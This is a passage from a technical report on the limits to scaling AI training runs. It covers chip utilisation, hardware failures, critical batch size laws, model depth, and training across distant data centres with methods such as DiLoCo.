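These percentages compare a large cluster with a smaller one, so they can be high even when utilisation is low in both. On Alps, each chip processed about 723 tokens per second. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 31% of an H100's 16-bit peak.

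The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection AI trained Beam, a sparse model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. The company trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in 72-chip racks. Utilisation was 21% when training ran steadily and 18% on average, because the cluster took time to regain full speed after each restart. Only 77% of the total time went into steps that contributed to the final model. Over the whole run, the chips therefore delivered about 14% of their peak performance.

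Beam's main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/6,000 of the threshold for H100s. Its utilisation was low for reasons that a model of ideal hardware mostly leaves out. For example, one small operation occupied so many of the chip's processing units that communication could not run at the same time. Reflection AI replaced the software for that operation, which shortened each step by 10%. Beam also has relatively few active parameters, and the GB300 has more than twice the H100's 16-bit speed, so each chip needs more work to stay busy.

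Utilisation was even lower in later stages of Beam's training, at 13.7% with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of up to 512,000. These figures exaggerate the drop because Reflection AI does not count the central operations of attention, which make up a larger share of the work as texts get longer.

Beam almost certainly ran below 80% of what a single chip can sustain, so it was already outside the efficient range as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define it. Their threshold is therefore better read as the largest run that could be efficient with excellent software than as a forecast of when utilisation will start to fall.

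Steps in current runs also take much longer than the minimum set by delay. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average step time of about 20 seconds on Meta's clusters. That is more than 5,000 times the 3.6 milliseconds in the latency calculation, although the two figures are for different models and probably different batch sizes.

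### Failures

In ordinary training, one broken chip stops the whole cluster. The software has to find the fault, replace the server, reconnect the chips and return to the last saved copy of the model. Developers can keep the lost time small on clusters of up to a few tens of thousands of chips. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent 97% of its time training. Salpekar and colleagues report 95–97% for a job on about 32,000 chips, where hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Faulty chip memory was the most common cause.

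Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to recover, which could leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training.

The failure rate behind this estimate is uncertain. The job on 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight per server, would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and 10-minute recoveries would leave 80% of the time for training. Beam's run was closer to the higher rate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a total of 103 recoveries in about 20 days of use, equivalent to one every 17 minutes on 100,000 chips. Training typically resumed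 after about 10 minutes, but the cluster took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal utilisation. After Reflection AI fixed several causes of lost time, the productive share of time rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

Salpekar and colleagues reduce the losses by keeping the rest of the cluster running. They train 10 to 20 copies of the model on different data, each on thousands of chips. When a chip fails, only its copy stops. After restarting, that copy fetches the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero to the next update, which brings it back in line with the others. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the pause after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, which would raise the productive share from 44% to 80%. They found no significant loss of model quality in experiments with 256 chips.

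Failures also lower the latency limit because they reduce productive training time, and the limit scales with the square of that time. If only 80% of the three months is productive, the limit falls from about 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP to 1.5 × 10³¹. At 44%, it falls to about 4 × 10³⁰.

Much larger clusters would need better ways to handle chip failures. A three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take about 6.4 million H100s at 40% utilisation. At Meta's estimated failure rate, one of them would fail every 17 seconds on average, which is less time than a 20-second training step takes. Even if developers divided the chips among 20 copies of the model, each copy would have a failure about every six minutes.

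Another approach is to give several groups of chips the same data, so that if one group fails, another can stand in for it. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated such a method with up to 600,000 chips. It shortened training by 40–50% compared with ordinary replication, but the chips had to do two to three times as much computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect failures to be manageable in clusters of a million chips or more. They may be right, but their thresholds leave out the substantial overhead of the methods tested so far.

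### What rack-scale hardware changes

Chips that share a fast network can work on a large block of parameters together, so moving from 8-chip servers to 72-chip racks raises the bandwidth threshold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives a rough estimate of the increase. Reflection AI's GB300s have a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second. Each chip's connection between racks runs at 400 gigabits per second, the same speed used for the H100s in the original calculation. Because the chips are faster but the connection isn't, the block has to be about 60,000 numbers wide instead of 26,400. But 72 chips share the work, so if they still process about 590 tokens at a time, they finish a multiplication in about 26 microseconds instead of 104. The threshold rises about 16-fold, to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

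With 800 gigabits per second between racks, the multiplication would take less than 7 microseconds. Delay would then become the main constraint, and the threshold would be about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP if the 9-microsecond figure held. Nobody has simulated these cases with the full model.

*I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2024) independently modelled a similar system. It assumed a $100 billion project with 1.67 million chips in 72-chip racks, split between two data centres and training a dense model of about 100 trillion parameters. The chips would spend only 5% of each step waiting for the network, or 20% with a sparse model of the same total size. If the links inside each rack were as slow as those between racks, these shares would exceed 40% and 75%. Congestion has a smaller effect in the model. With an existing method of controlling traffic, it raises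 the waiting time from 5% to 8% of each step for the dense model and from 20% to 25% for the sparse one.

These results are evidence that fast racks help, but they do not show that a run of this size could finish in three months. Gherghescu and colleagues chose a model that would take their cluster four years to train at full speed, even in 4-bit arithmetic. The run would also need a batch of about 3 billion tokens, about 700 times the batch in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation. This is because they divide the model into 134 pipeline stages and train 696 copies of it on sequences of 32,000 tokens, and each copy needs at least 134 sequences in progress to keep every stage busy.

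Racks help less with the latency limit. If every exchange stayed inside one rack, a multiplication and exchange could take about 7 microseconds, and the limit would rise from 2.3 × 10³¹ to about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. But a run near the limit would have to divide each layer among far more than the 72 chips in a rack. In Epoch AI's example with 2,000 chips per layer, only about half of the exchanges would stay inside a rack, and a multiplication and exchange would take 29 microseconds on average. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the limit would then be about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the original figure.

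Epoch AI expects latency to be the hardest of these constraints to overcome. Latency improved more slowly than any other important measure of hardware performance between the V100, released in 2017, and the H100.

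## How far batch size can grow and layers can be cut

The latency limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP assumes batches of 4 million tokens and models with 100 layers, and it grows with the square of the ratio of batch size to layer count. In most experiments, training on more data allows larger batches, but estimates of how fast the useful batch size grows differ. Depending on the growth law, the limit could be anywhere from about 5 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Making models shallower would also raise the limit, but researchers have studied that much less.

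### Why large batches stop helping

The gradient from one batch estimates the gradient over all the training data. Each example gives a slightly different gradient, and averaging over more examples cancels more of these differences. When the batch is very small, the estimate is mostly noise, so the optimiser can only take short steps. Enlarging the batch reduces the noise until any two batches give almost the same gradient. Beyond that point, doubling the batch doubles the work per step but barely improves the estimate.

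McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for this. A longer step reduces the loss (the model's prediction error) in proportion to its length, but the curvature of the loss imposes a penalty that grows with the square of the length, and noise adds to the penalty. With the best possible step length,

loss reduction = maximum / (1 + noise scale / batch size).

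The maximum improvement in loss from one step is what a noise-free gradient would achieve. In its simplest form, the noise scale is the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Over a whole run, the formula gives a trade-off between the number of steps and the amount of data needed to reach a given loss.

| Batch size / noise scale | Loss reduction per step, share of maximum | Steps, multiple of minimum | Data, multiple of minimum |
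|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.1 | 11 |

At the critical batch size described by McCandlish and colleagues, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. A batch ten times as large takes 45% fewer steps but 5.5 times as much data.

The formula for the latency limit leaves out this extra data. If 4 million tokens is the critical batch size in this sense, a run needs twice as many tokens, and therefore twice as many steps, as the formula assumes. The largest model that could finish training in three months would then have half as many parameters.

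McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, from image recognition to the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude, even though the derivation relies on assumptions that they call unfounded. The noise scale seems to be a worse predictor for modern language models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that it was several orders of magnitude below the directly measured critical batch size.

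### How fast the critical batch size grows

For their main results, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. They reason that as a model gets closer to the true distribution of text, more examples are needed to detect the remaining difference and work out how to adjust the parameters. The noise scale should therefore be inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of the loss that a better model could remove. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, reducible loss is roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute. The sixth-root relationship between batch size and compute is a conjecture. It implies that a millionfold increase in compute would allow batches only ten times as large.

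DeepSeek published a much steeper law in 2024, in which batch size grows roughly as the cube root of compute (the exponent is 0.327). But this law describes the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data. The critical batch size is usually larger, because developers can accept some wasted data in return for fewer steps.

Later experiments suggest that the critical batch size depends more on the amount of data than on compute. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted how many steps each batch size needed to reach the same loss. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which a run needs 20% more data than it would with the optimal batch size. It roughly tripled with ten times as much data, but grew by only about 20% when the model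 was ten times as large and the amount of data stayed the same.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters on 2 to 549 billion tokens. Using the definition from 2018, they found that

critical batch size ≈ 96 × (training tokens)^0.462,

with the batch measured in tokens. This is close to the square root of the dataset size. Zhang and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.47 with different data, shorter texts and a different way of adjusting the step length during training. The agreement is good evidence for the growth rate, at least for small models.

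Merrill and colleagues used a method that needs less compute on OLMo, a family of open models. They took copies saved at different points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical batch size was the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. It started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. The curve was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

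This plateau is hard to reconcile with steady growth. An average over the whole run would keep rising for a while after the plateau began, because the early small batches would make up a smaller share of the run, but it could never exceed the plateau. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curves would produce the square-root law. Their measurements may also be too low, because each branch had only a short time to recover from the change in batch size.

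They then trained a model on 608 billion tokens, starting with batches of 4 million tokens and doubling the size twice. This run took 43% fewer steps than one that stayed at 4 million, and its final loss was slightly lower. A third run used batches of 17 million tokens throughout. It took 75% fewer steps than the small-batch run, and its final loss was only 0.002 higher. Starting with overly large batches therefore did little lasting harm to the loss, although the third run did somewhat worse on a set of question-answering tasks.

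### Newer results and extrapolation

Studies from 2026 question the theory behind the critical batch size. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined a common schedule in which the optimiser keeps its step length constant for most of the run. The 2018 formula implies that a larger batch always needs more data to reach a given loss. In the paper's experiments, with models of up to 1 billion parameters, this was true early in training, but later the larger batches needed less data. The best batch size also rose during training. If this is true of larger models, using big batches late in a run would save data as well as time.

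*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) fitted a law with separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps. The optimal batch size again does not depend on model size, and it grows with the number of tokens to the power 0.566. The largest batch size that wastes at most 5% of compute is about four times the smallest, so developers have some freedom around the optimum.

Schaipp also restates earlier laws for the optimal batch size as functions of the amount of training data. For 100 billion training tokens, the laws of Bergsma and colleagues, Schaipp and DeepSeek give batch sizes of 1.0, 1.1 and 3.2 million tokens. For 2,000 trillion training tokens, they give about 45 million, 300 million and 2.9 billion. The largest estimate is therefore about three times the smallest at a scale researchers can test, but more than sixty times the smallest at the scale that matters for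 the latency limit.

Using the law for the critical batch size requires a similar extrapolation. The law gives 1.1 billion tokens for the same dataset of 2,000 trillion, which is about 3,600 times as large as the largest dataset Bergsma and colleagues used. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, provides a partial check because it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, 27 times their largest dataset. For that much data, the law gives a critical batch size of about 117 million tokens, and DeepSeek used at most 63 million. This is consistent with the law, but DeepSeek may have been able to use larger batches, or may have wasted some data by using batches this large.

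### Optimisers for large batches

The optimiser can also change how large a batch is useful. LAMB, an optimiser designed for large batches, cut the training time of the language model BERT from three days to 76 minutes. Its developers raised the batch from 65,000 tokens to 4 million, but doubling it from 8 to 17 million gave no further speedup. Bergsma and colleagues calculate a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for BERT's 85 billion tokens of data, so LAMB seems to have made batches up to the critical size usable without raising that size.

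Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, may do more to increase batch size. It adjusts each layer's parameters as a whole matrix, whereas the standard optimiser, AdamW, scales each parameter's update separately. Schaipp cites a 2025 study by the company Essential AI as evidence that Muon allows larger batches, but has not tested how Muon would change the growth law. If Muon doubled the useful batch size at every scale, the latency limit would at least quadruple, but making batch size grow faster with scale would raise it far more.

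Other training methods might also allow larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tests a method that keeps a model's parameters on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. With 10.4 billion training tokens, the lowest loss varied by at most 0.004 across batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. Bergsma and colleagues tested almost the same range with AdamW on 12.1 billion tokens, and the loss rose by 0.027. The two studies used different models and data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

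Second-order optimisers, which estimate the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, could in principle greatly raise the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that they will become practical for the largest runs, because measuring the curvature exactly takes too much computation and rough estimates can make training unstable.

### The latency limit under each growth law

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph extend their formula to cases where batch size and layers grow at different rates. They start from a reference run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP with batches of 4 million tokens and 100 layers. If both grow as powers of compute,

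limit = R × (F / R)^(1 / (1 − 2a)),

where R is the compute of the reference run, F is the limit with a fixed ratio (2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP) and a is the exponent for batch size minus the exponent for layers. They estimate that the number of layers grows with parameters to the power 0.27, which means compute to the power 0.135. At 20 tokens per parameter, the dataset grows with the square root of compute, so the law of Bergsma and colleagues gives batch size an exponent of 0.231.

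| Batch size | Latency limit (FLOP) | Batch at the limit (tokens) | Layers at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 17 million tokens (OLMo plateau) | 5 × 10³⁰ | 17 million | 930 |
| Stays at 63 million tokens (DeepSeek-V3) | 4 × 10³¹ | 63 million | 1,200 |
| Grows with compute^(1/6) | 8 × 10³¹ | 100 million | 1,400 |
| Grows with data^0.462 | 2 × 10³³ | 720 million | 2,100 |
| Grows with compute^0.327 | 2 × 10³⁶ | 62 billion | 5,400 |

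The first two rows use the stated batch size from the start instead of 4 million. For the last row, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP and note that such a run would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

The second row matters most for whether the original limit is plausible. If developers never used batches larger than DeepSeek-V3's, the limit would still be about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, slightly above the original figure. A much lower limit would require those batches to be inefficient even for far larger datasets, and only the OLMo plateau suggests that they would be.

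The limits in the higher rows depend on the starting batch size as well as its growth rate. For the reference run, which would use about a trillion tokens, the formula of Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 34 million tokens instead of 4 million. Starting from 34 million raises the limit in the fourth row to about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP. That figure again leaves out the doubling of data at the critical batch size, which would lower it several times over.

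If batch size grows with data, training on more tokens per parameter also adds less time than the simple formula implies. At Nesov's ratio of 240 tokens per parameter, a run uses 3.5 times as many tokens as a run with the same compute at a ratio of 20. But it can use batches 1.8 times as large, and its smaller model has about 30% fewer layers. The number of sequential operations therefore rises by only about 40%, and the latency limit falls by a factor of 2.3 instead of 12.

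Sparse models add another uncertainty. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the limit is inversely proportional to the number of experts, because they assume that the data has to grow with the total number of parameters. A model with 64 experts would need batches eight times as large as a dense model's to reach the same limit. In their simulations, they assume that batch size grows with the square root of the number of experts, which exactly offsets the reduction in the limit, but they have no direct evidence that batch size can grow this way.

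Larger batches also let training runs grow further before utilisation starts to fall. In H100 simulations by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, replacing the sixth-root law with DeepSeek's law raises this threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They expect a far smaller gain from better connections between chips.

### Fewer layers

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how performance depends on the balance between a model's width and its depth. They therefore fitted a rule to the models in the Chinchilla study:

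layers ≈ 3.67 × (parameters in millions)^0.27.

This gives 24 layers for a model with 1 billion parameters and 82 for one with 100 billion. It fits those models closely, but it describes the shapes their designers chose and does not show that shallower models would have performed worse.

OpenAI researchers tested this more directly in their 2020 study of scaling laws. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower layers, both with roughly 1.5 billion parameters. Lowering the loss by 3% there took somewhat less than twice the compute. Cutting the number of layers to an eighth would raise the latency limit at least 64-fold, so a developer near the limit would accept the extra compute. But a model at the limit would have hundreds of thousands of times as many parameters, and the penalty for having few layers could be much larger at that scale.

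Shallower models would probably still tolerate large batches. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a model from 151 to 604 million parameters, once by doubling its width and once by quadrupling its depth, and batch size affected training almost identically in both larger models. Bergsma and colleagues also used models of different shapes, from 10 layers at 610 million parameters to 32 layers at 266 million, and one law described them reasonably well.

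Pruning experiments suggest that many layers in existing models contribute little. In 2024, Gromov and colleagues removed up to half the layers of some open models, retrained them briefly and found only small losses on question-answering tests. If developers could train models with half the layers from the start, the latency limit would at least quadruple. But developers had trained the pruned models at full depth, and the removed layers may have been important for learning even if the finished models could do without them.

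Some models also run parts of a layer in parallel. A standard layer first applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and Google's PaLM, from 2022, do both at the same time. Google reported that this made training about 15% faster, with a small loss of quality at 8 billion parameters and none at 62 billion. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph already assume this arrangement, so it cannot raise their limit further. If attention had to run separately and this doubled the number of multiplications in sequence, the limit would fall to a quarter of its value, assuming a fixed ratio of batch size to layers.

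## Training one model across distant data centres

Copies of a model that process different data need to exchange results only once per step, so developers can put them in different data centres. With enough dedicated fibre, a run could span thousands of kilometres and take only about 5% longer. Most of the extra time would come from sending trillions of numbers over the links, not from the distance. Nvidia has trained a large model across about 1,000 kilometres with almost no loss of speed, but so far only calculations suggest that training could work across dozens of sites and millions of chips.

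### Why developers might split a run

The main reason to train one model across distant data centres is electricity. A utility can often supply a few hundred megawatts near an existing power plant more easily than several gigawatts in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, cites the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, who thought that some sites could readily take one gigawatt but that five would be harder. Smaller sites are also less risky for utilities, because if an AI company goes bankrupt, a utility can find new customers for 300 MW more easily than for 5 GW.

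Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing both the power and the space of a single facility. A company that can train one model across several sites can keep adding new ones after its first campus is full.

### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

To study the effects of distance, Epoch AI designed a hypothetical training run that draws 10 GW. Its data centres are near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre connects the data centres, which together hold about 3.7 million chips in 51,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, the cluster could perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 100 times the estimate for training Grok 4.

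Epoch AI assumes a sparse model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. The law of Bergsma and colleagues gives a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run takes about 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each.

The sites use data parallelism, and each takes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity. In the all-reduce, partial sums of the gradients travel around the ring in both directions until they meet, and the totals travel back the same way. In all, the signals cover a distance equal to one full circuit, and each link carries about one number per parameter in each direction. The time for an exchange is therefore

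exchange time = ring length × delay per kilometre + parameters × bits per number / bandwidth.

At 5 microseconds per kilometre, the first term is 24 milliseconds. The gradients take up 16 bits per parameter, or about 1.15 petabits (million billion bits) in total. Links of 6 petabits per second would carry them in 192 milliseconds. The switches add less than a millisecond, so the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, or 4.5% of the computing time. Even if the chips did nothing else during each exchange, the exchanges would add less than five days to a 100-day run. The sites could reduce the added time by running part of each exchange during the backward pass.

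Bandwidth accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the exchange time. Doubling the length of the ring would add 24 milliseconds, while halving the bandwidth would add 192. Faster fibre would therefore help little. Hollow-core fibre would save only 8 milliseconds per step on this ring. Microsoft already uses it in some regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft expects to commercialize MicroLED datacenter cables by late 2027*.

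### What the network would cost

Each link in the ring would carry six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. This would take about 120 pairs of fibres, with 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second on each pair. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre and the fibre another $6,700, or about $290 million for the ring. Switches add $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 0.5% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

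The estimate seems too low because it omits transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. With 7,500 channels per link and a transceiver at each end of every channel, the ring would need about 345,000. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion. The network would still cost less than 1% of the combined cost of the buildings and racks.

### How the result depends on batch size

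The exchange takes the same time regardless of batch size, so the scenario depends on very large batches. If batches could be no larger than DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens, the run would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each. A 220-millisecond exchange after every step would then lengthen training by about 80%, unless the sites could overlap much of it with the backward pass. More bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but the network ports at the smallest site can carry only about 44 petabits per second in total, or roughly 20 for each of its two links. At that rate an exchange would take about 80 milliseconds and lengthen training by 30%.

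Distance would matter much more for runs near the latency limit. A 24-millisecond exchange would lengthen the minimum step of 3.6 milliseconds nearly eightfold. The limit falls with the square of the step time, so it would drop about 60-fold, to roughly 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, even with unlimited bandwidth. This lower limit would still be eight times the size of Epoch AI's hypothetical run.

The scenario also assumes that developers can keep hundreds of thousands of chips busy inside each site, so it measures only the difficulty that distance adds.

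### DiLoCo: synchronising every few hundred steps

Developers without such a network can let the sites communicate less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, a way of training one model on many separate devices. It repeats four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same shared copy of the parameters.
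2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H ordinary steps, typically 30 to 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones. The sites then average these differences.
4. An outer optimiser treats the average difference as a gradient and uses it to update the shared parameters. Every site receives the result and begins the next round.

With k sites, the average is

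average change = (1/k) × sum over sites of (shared parameters − site's parameters after H steps).

If the outer optimiser simply subtracted this change, the new shared model would be the average of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the earlier updates.

Each exchange sends as much data as in ordinary data parallelism but happens only once every H steps. The drawback is that the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, because each site updates its copy without the gradients from the other sites.

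In the main experiment, eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model synchronised every 500 steps. The final model had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same data and compute, but a batch eight times the normal size, reached 15.30. Training with the normal batch for eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. DiLoCo's perplexity was only 2.9% higher when the copies synchronised every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50.

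Adding more copies helped much less. Going from 8 to 64 copies used eight times as much data and compute but lowered perplexity by less than 1%. The study's models had at most 400 million parameters, and most runs started from a model that had already received some ordinary training.

### Streaming DiLoCo

The original DiLoCo method saves less bandwidth than the number of exchanges suggests, because the sites send everything at once and wait for it to arrive. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth needed to train a 405-billion-parameter model. For the sites to compute for half the time, ordinary data parallelism needed 127 gigabits per second between them, and DiLoCo with 100 local steps needed 2. For them to compute for 95% of the time, the figures were 324 and 34, so the saving fell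 from about 60-fold to about tenfold.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes to DiLoCo. The sites synchronise the model in fragments of three layers at different times, which spreads out the traffic. They keep training while a fragment is in transit, and merge the update into their own parameters when it arrives. They send each number in 4 bits, but add the numbers up in 32-bit arithmetic.

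The researchers compared Streaming DiLoCo with ordinary training on a 1-billion-parameter model, using two copies and 250 billion tokens. Both runs reached a loss of 2.45. Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two question-answering tests and about two percentage points lower on a third. It sent 11 terabytes between the sites instead of 4,418, a 400-fold reduction. Synchronising every 100 steps reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and using fewer bits for each number reduced it by a further factor of four. On a link of one gigabit per second, they estimate that the run would take about 9 hours instead of 46 days.

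Letting the sites keep training while they exchange updates also avoids most of the slowdown caused by distance. Light takes about 100 milliseconds to travel halfway around the world in fibre, while a training step on a large model can take several seconds. In a 500-million-parameter model, updates that arrived up to ten steps late raised the loss by less than 0.2%.

The three changes may depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested late updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without dividing it into fragments. The loss spiked sharply, and training broke down after about 900 steps under one group of settings and about 500 under another. Sending one fragment at a time therefore seems to keep training stable as well as save bandwidth.

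### How quality changes with scale

Charles and colleagues tested whether DiLoCo's results hold as models grow. They tuned DiLoCo and ordinary data-parallel training on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the fitted trends to choose settings for two larger models. DiLoCo's copies of the model synchronised every 30 steps. The table shows how DiLoCo's loss differed from that of data-parallel training on the same number of tokens. A positive figure means DiLoCo produced the worse model.

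| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty shrinks with model size and grows with the number of copies. Charles and colleagues expect DiLoCo to keep improving relative to ordinary training, but their largest run gives some reason for doubt. Their fitted laws imply that four copies would match ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters and reach about 0.4% lower loss at 10 billion. The measured loss at 10 billion was 0.3% higher than with ordinary training. The difference is small and may come from settings they predicted instead of tuning.

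The outer optimiser slightly lowered the loss at every model size even when training a single copy, with nothing to synchronise, so it accounts for part of DiLoCo's good results with two copies. DiLoCo also works with larger batches, which means fewer sequential steps. At 10 billion parameters, the fitted laws give a best batch size for two copies about three times as large as for ordinary training.

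Closing a 1% gap in loss can take much more compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from the same experiments that using eight copies is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much for the same result. If that penalty kept growing at the same rate, the 23 copies in the 10 GW scenario would need about 1.8 times as much. The developer would then waste nearly half of a $240 billion cluster to avoid building a network that costs one or two billion dollars. The penalty would probably be smaller for a model with trillions of parameters, but the developer would still have good reason to build the network.

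### Asynchronous versions

In DiLoCo and its streaming version, the sites still have to keep pace with one another, so a failure at one can stop the rest. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removes this requirement. A central program running on ordinary processors collects one fragment of the model at a time from whichever groups of chips are ready. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, updates the fragment and sends it back. A group that has failed rejoins later with up-to-date parameters.

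In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated hardware failures for a cluster of 1.2 million chips, assuming each chip fails once a year. With the chips split into eight groups, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training if the software could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and 27% if it could not. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these simulated failures scored an average of 69.8% on text tests, compared with 69.7% for ordinary training. Results were also similar without failures for models with up to 9 billion parameters, though the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

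The method can also combine chips of different speeds, but only if the central program waits briefly for the slower ones. When the program updated the model as soon as any one group was ready, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. A short waiting period raised the score to 37.0% without leaving any chips idle.

Developers could use this flexibility to borrow spare capacity at other sites. One experiment imitated chips that are free at certain times of day by raising the number of groups from 4 to 16 for part of the run and then lowering it again. This cut the training time by 38%, with no clear loss of quality. Ordinary training became only 20% faster with the same extra chips, because it lost time whenever the cluster changed size and had to exchange gradients over longer distances.

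### Runs across several sites so far

Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, using data parallelism. Epoch AI suspects, based on the model's likely compute, that Google used two to four buildings, perhaps on a single campus. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as other models trained in more than one data centre. Leading developers therefore already train their main models across several sites, but the companies have not disclosed the distances, which may be only a few kilometres.

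In 2025, Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 on 3,072 chips, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometres away in Ashburn, Virginia. This is the longest publicly measured distance for training a large model. Each site added up its own gradients and sent only the sums over the long link, in pieces, while the chips kept calculating. Training ran at over 96% of the speed of a single site with the same number of chips, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%. Nvidia gives no figures for the model's quality, but there is no obvious reason for it to suffer, because the sites exchanged gradients at every step, as they would in one building.

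A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the two sites and back. Light would make the round trip in about 10 milliseconds through a straight fibre, so the cable probably took a longer route. If the ring in Epoch AI's scenario had the same overhead, each exchange would take about 240 milliseconds instead of 220, or 5% of the computing time. The scenario differs more in scale, with 1,200 times as many chips and a model with 200 times as many parameters.

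*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a much smaller model, with 12 billion parameters, across four US regions connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about a millionth of the bandwidth in Epoch AI's scenario. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation over the same kind of link. Google does not give the distances between the regions.

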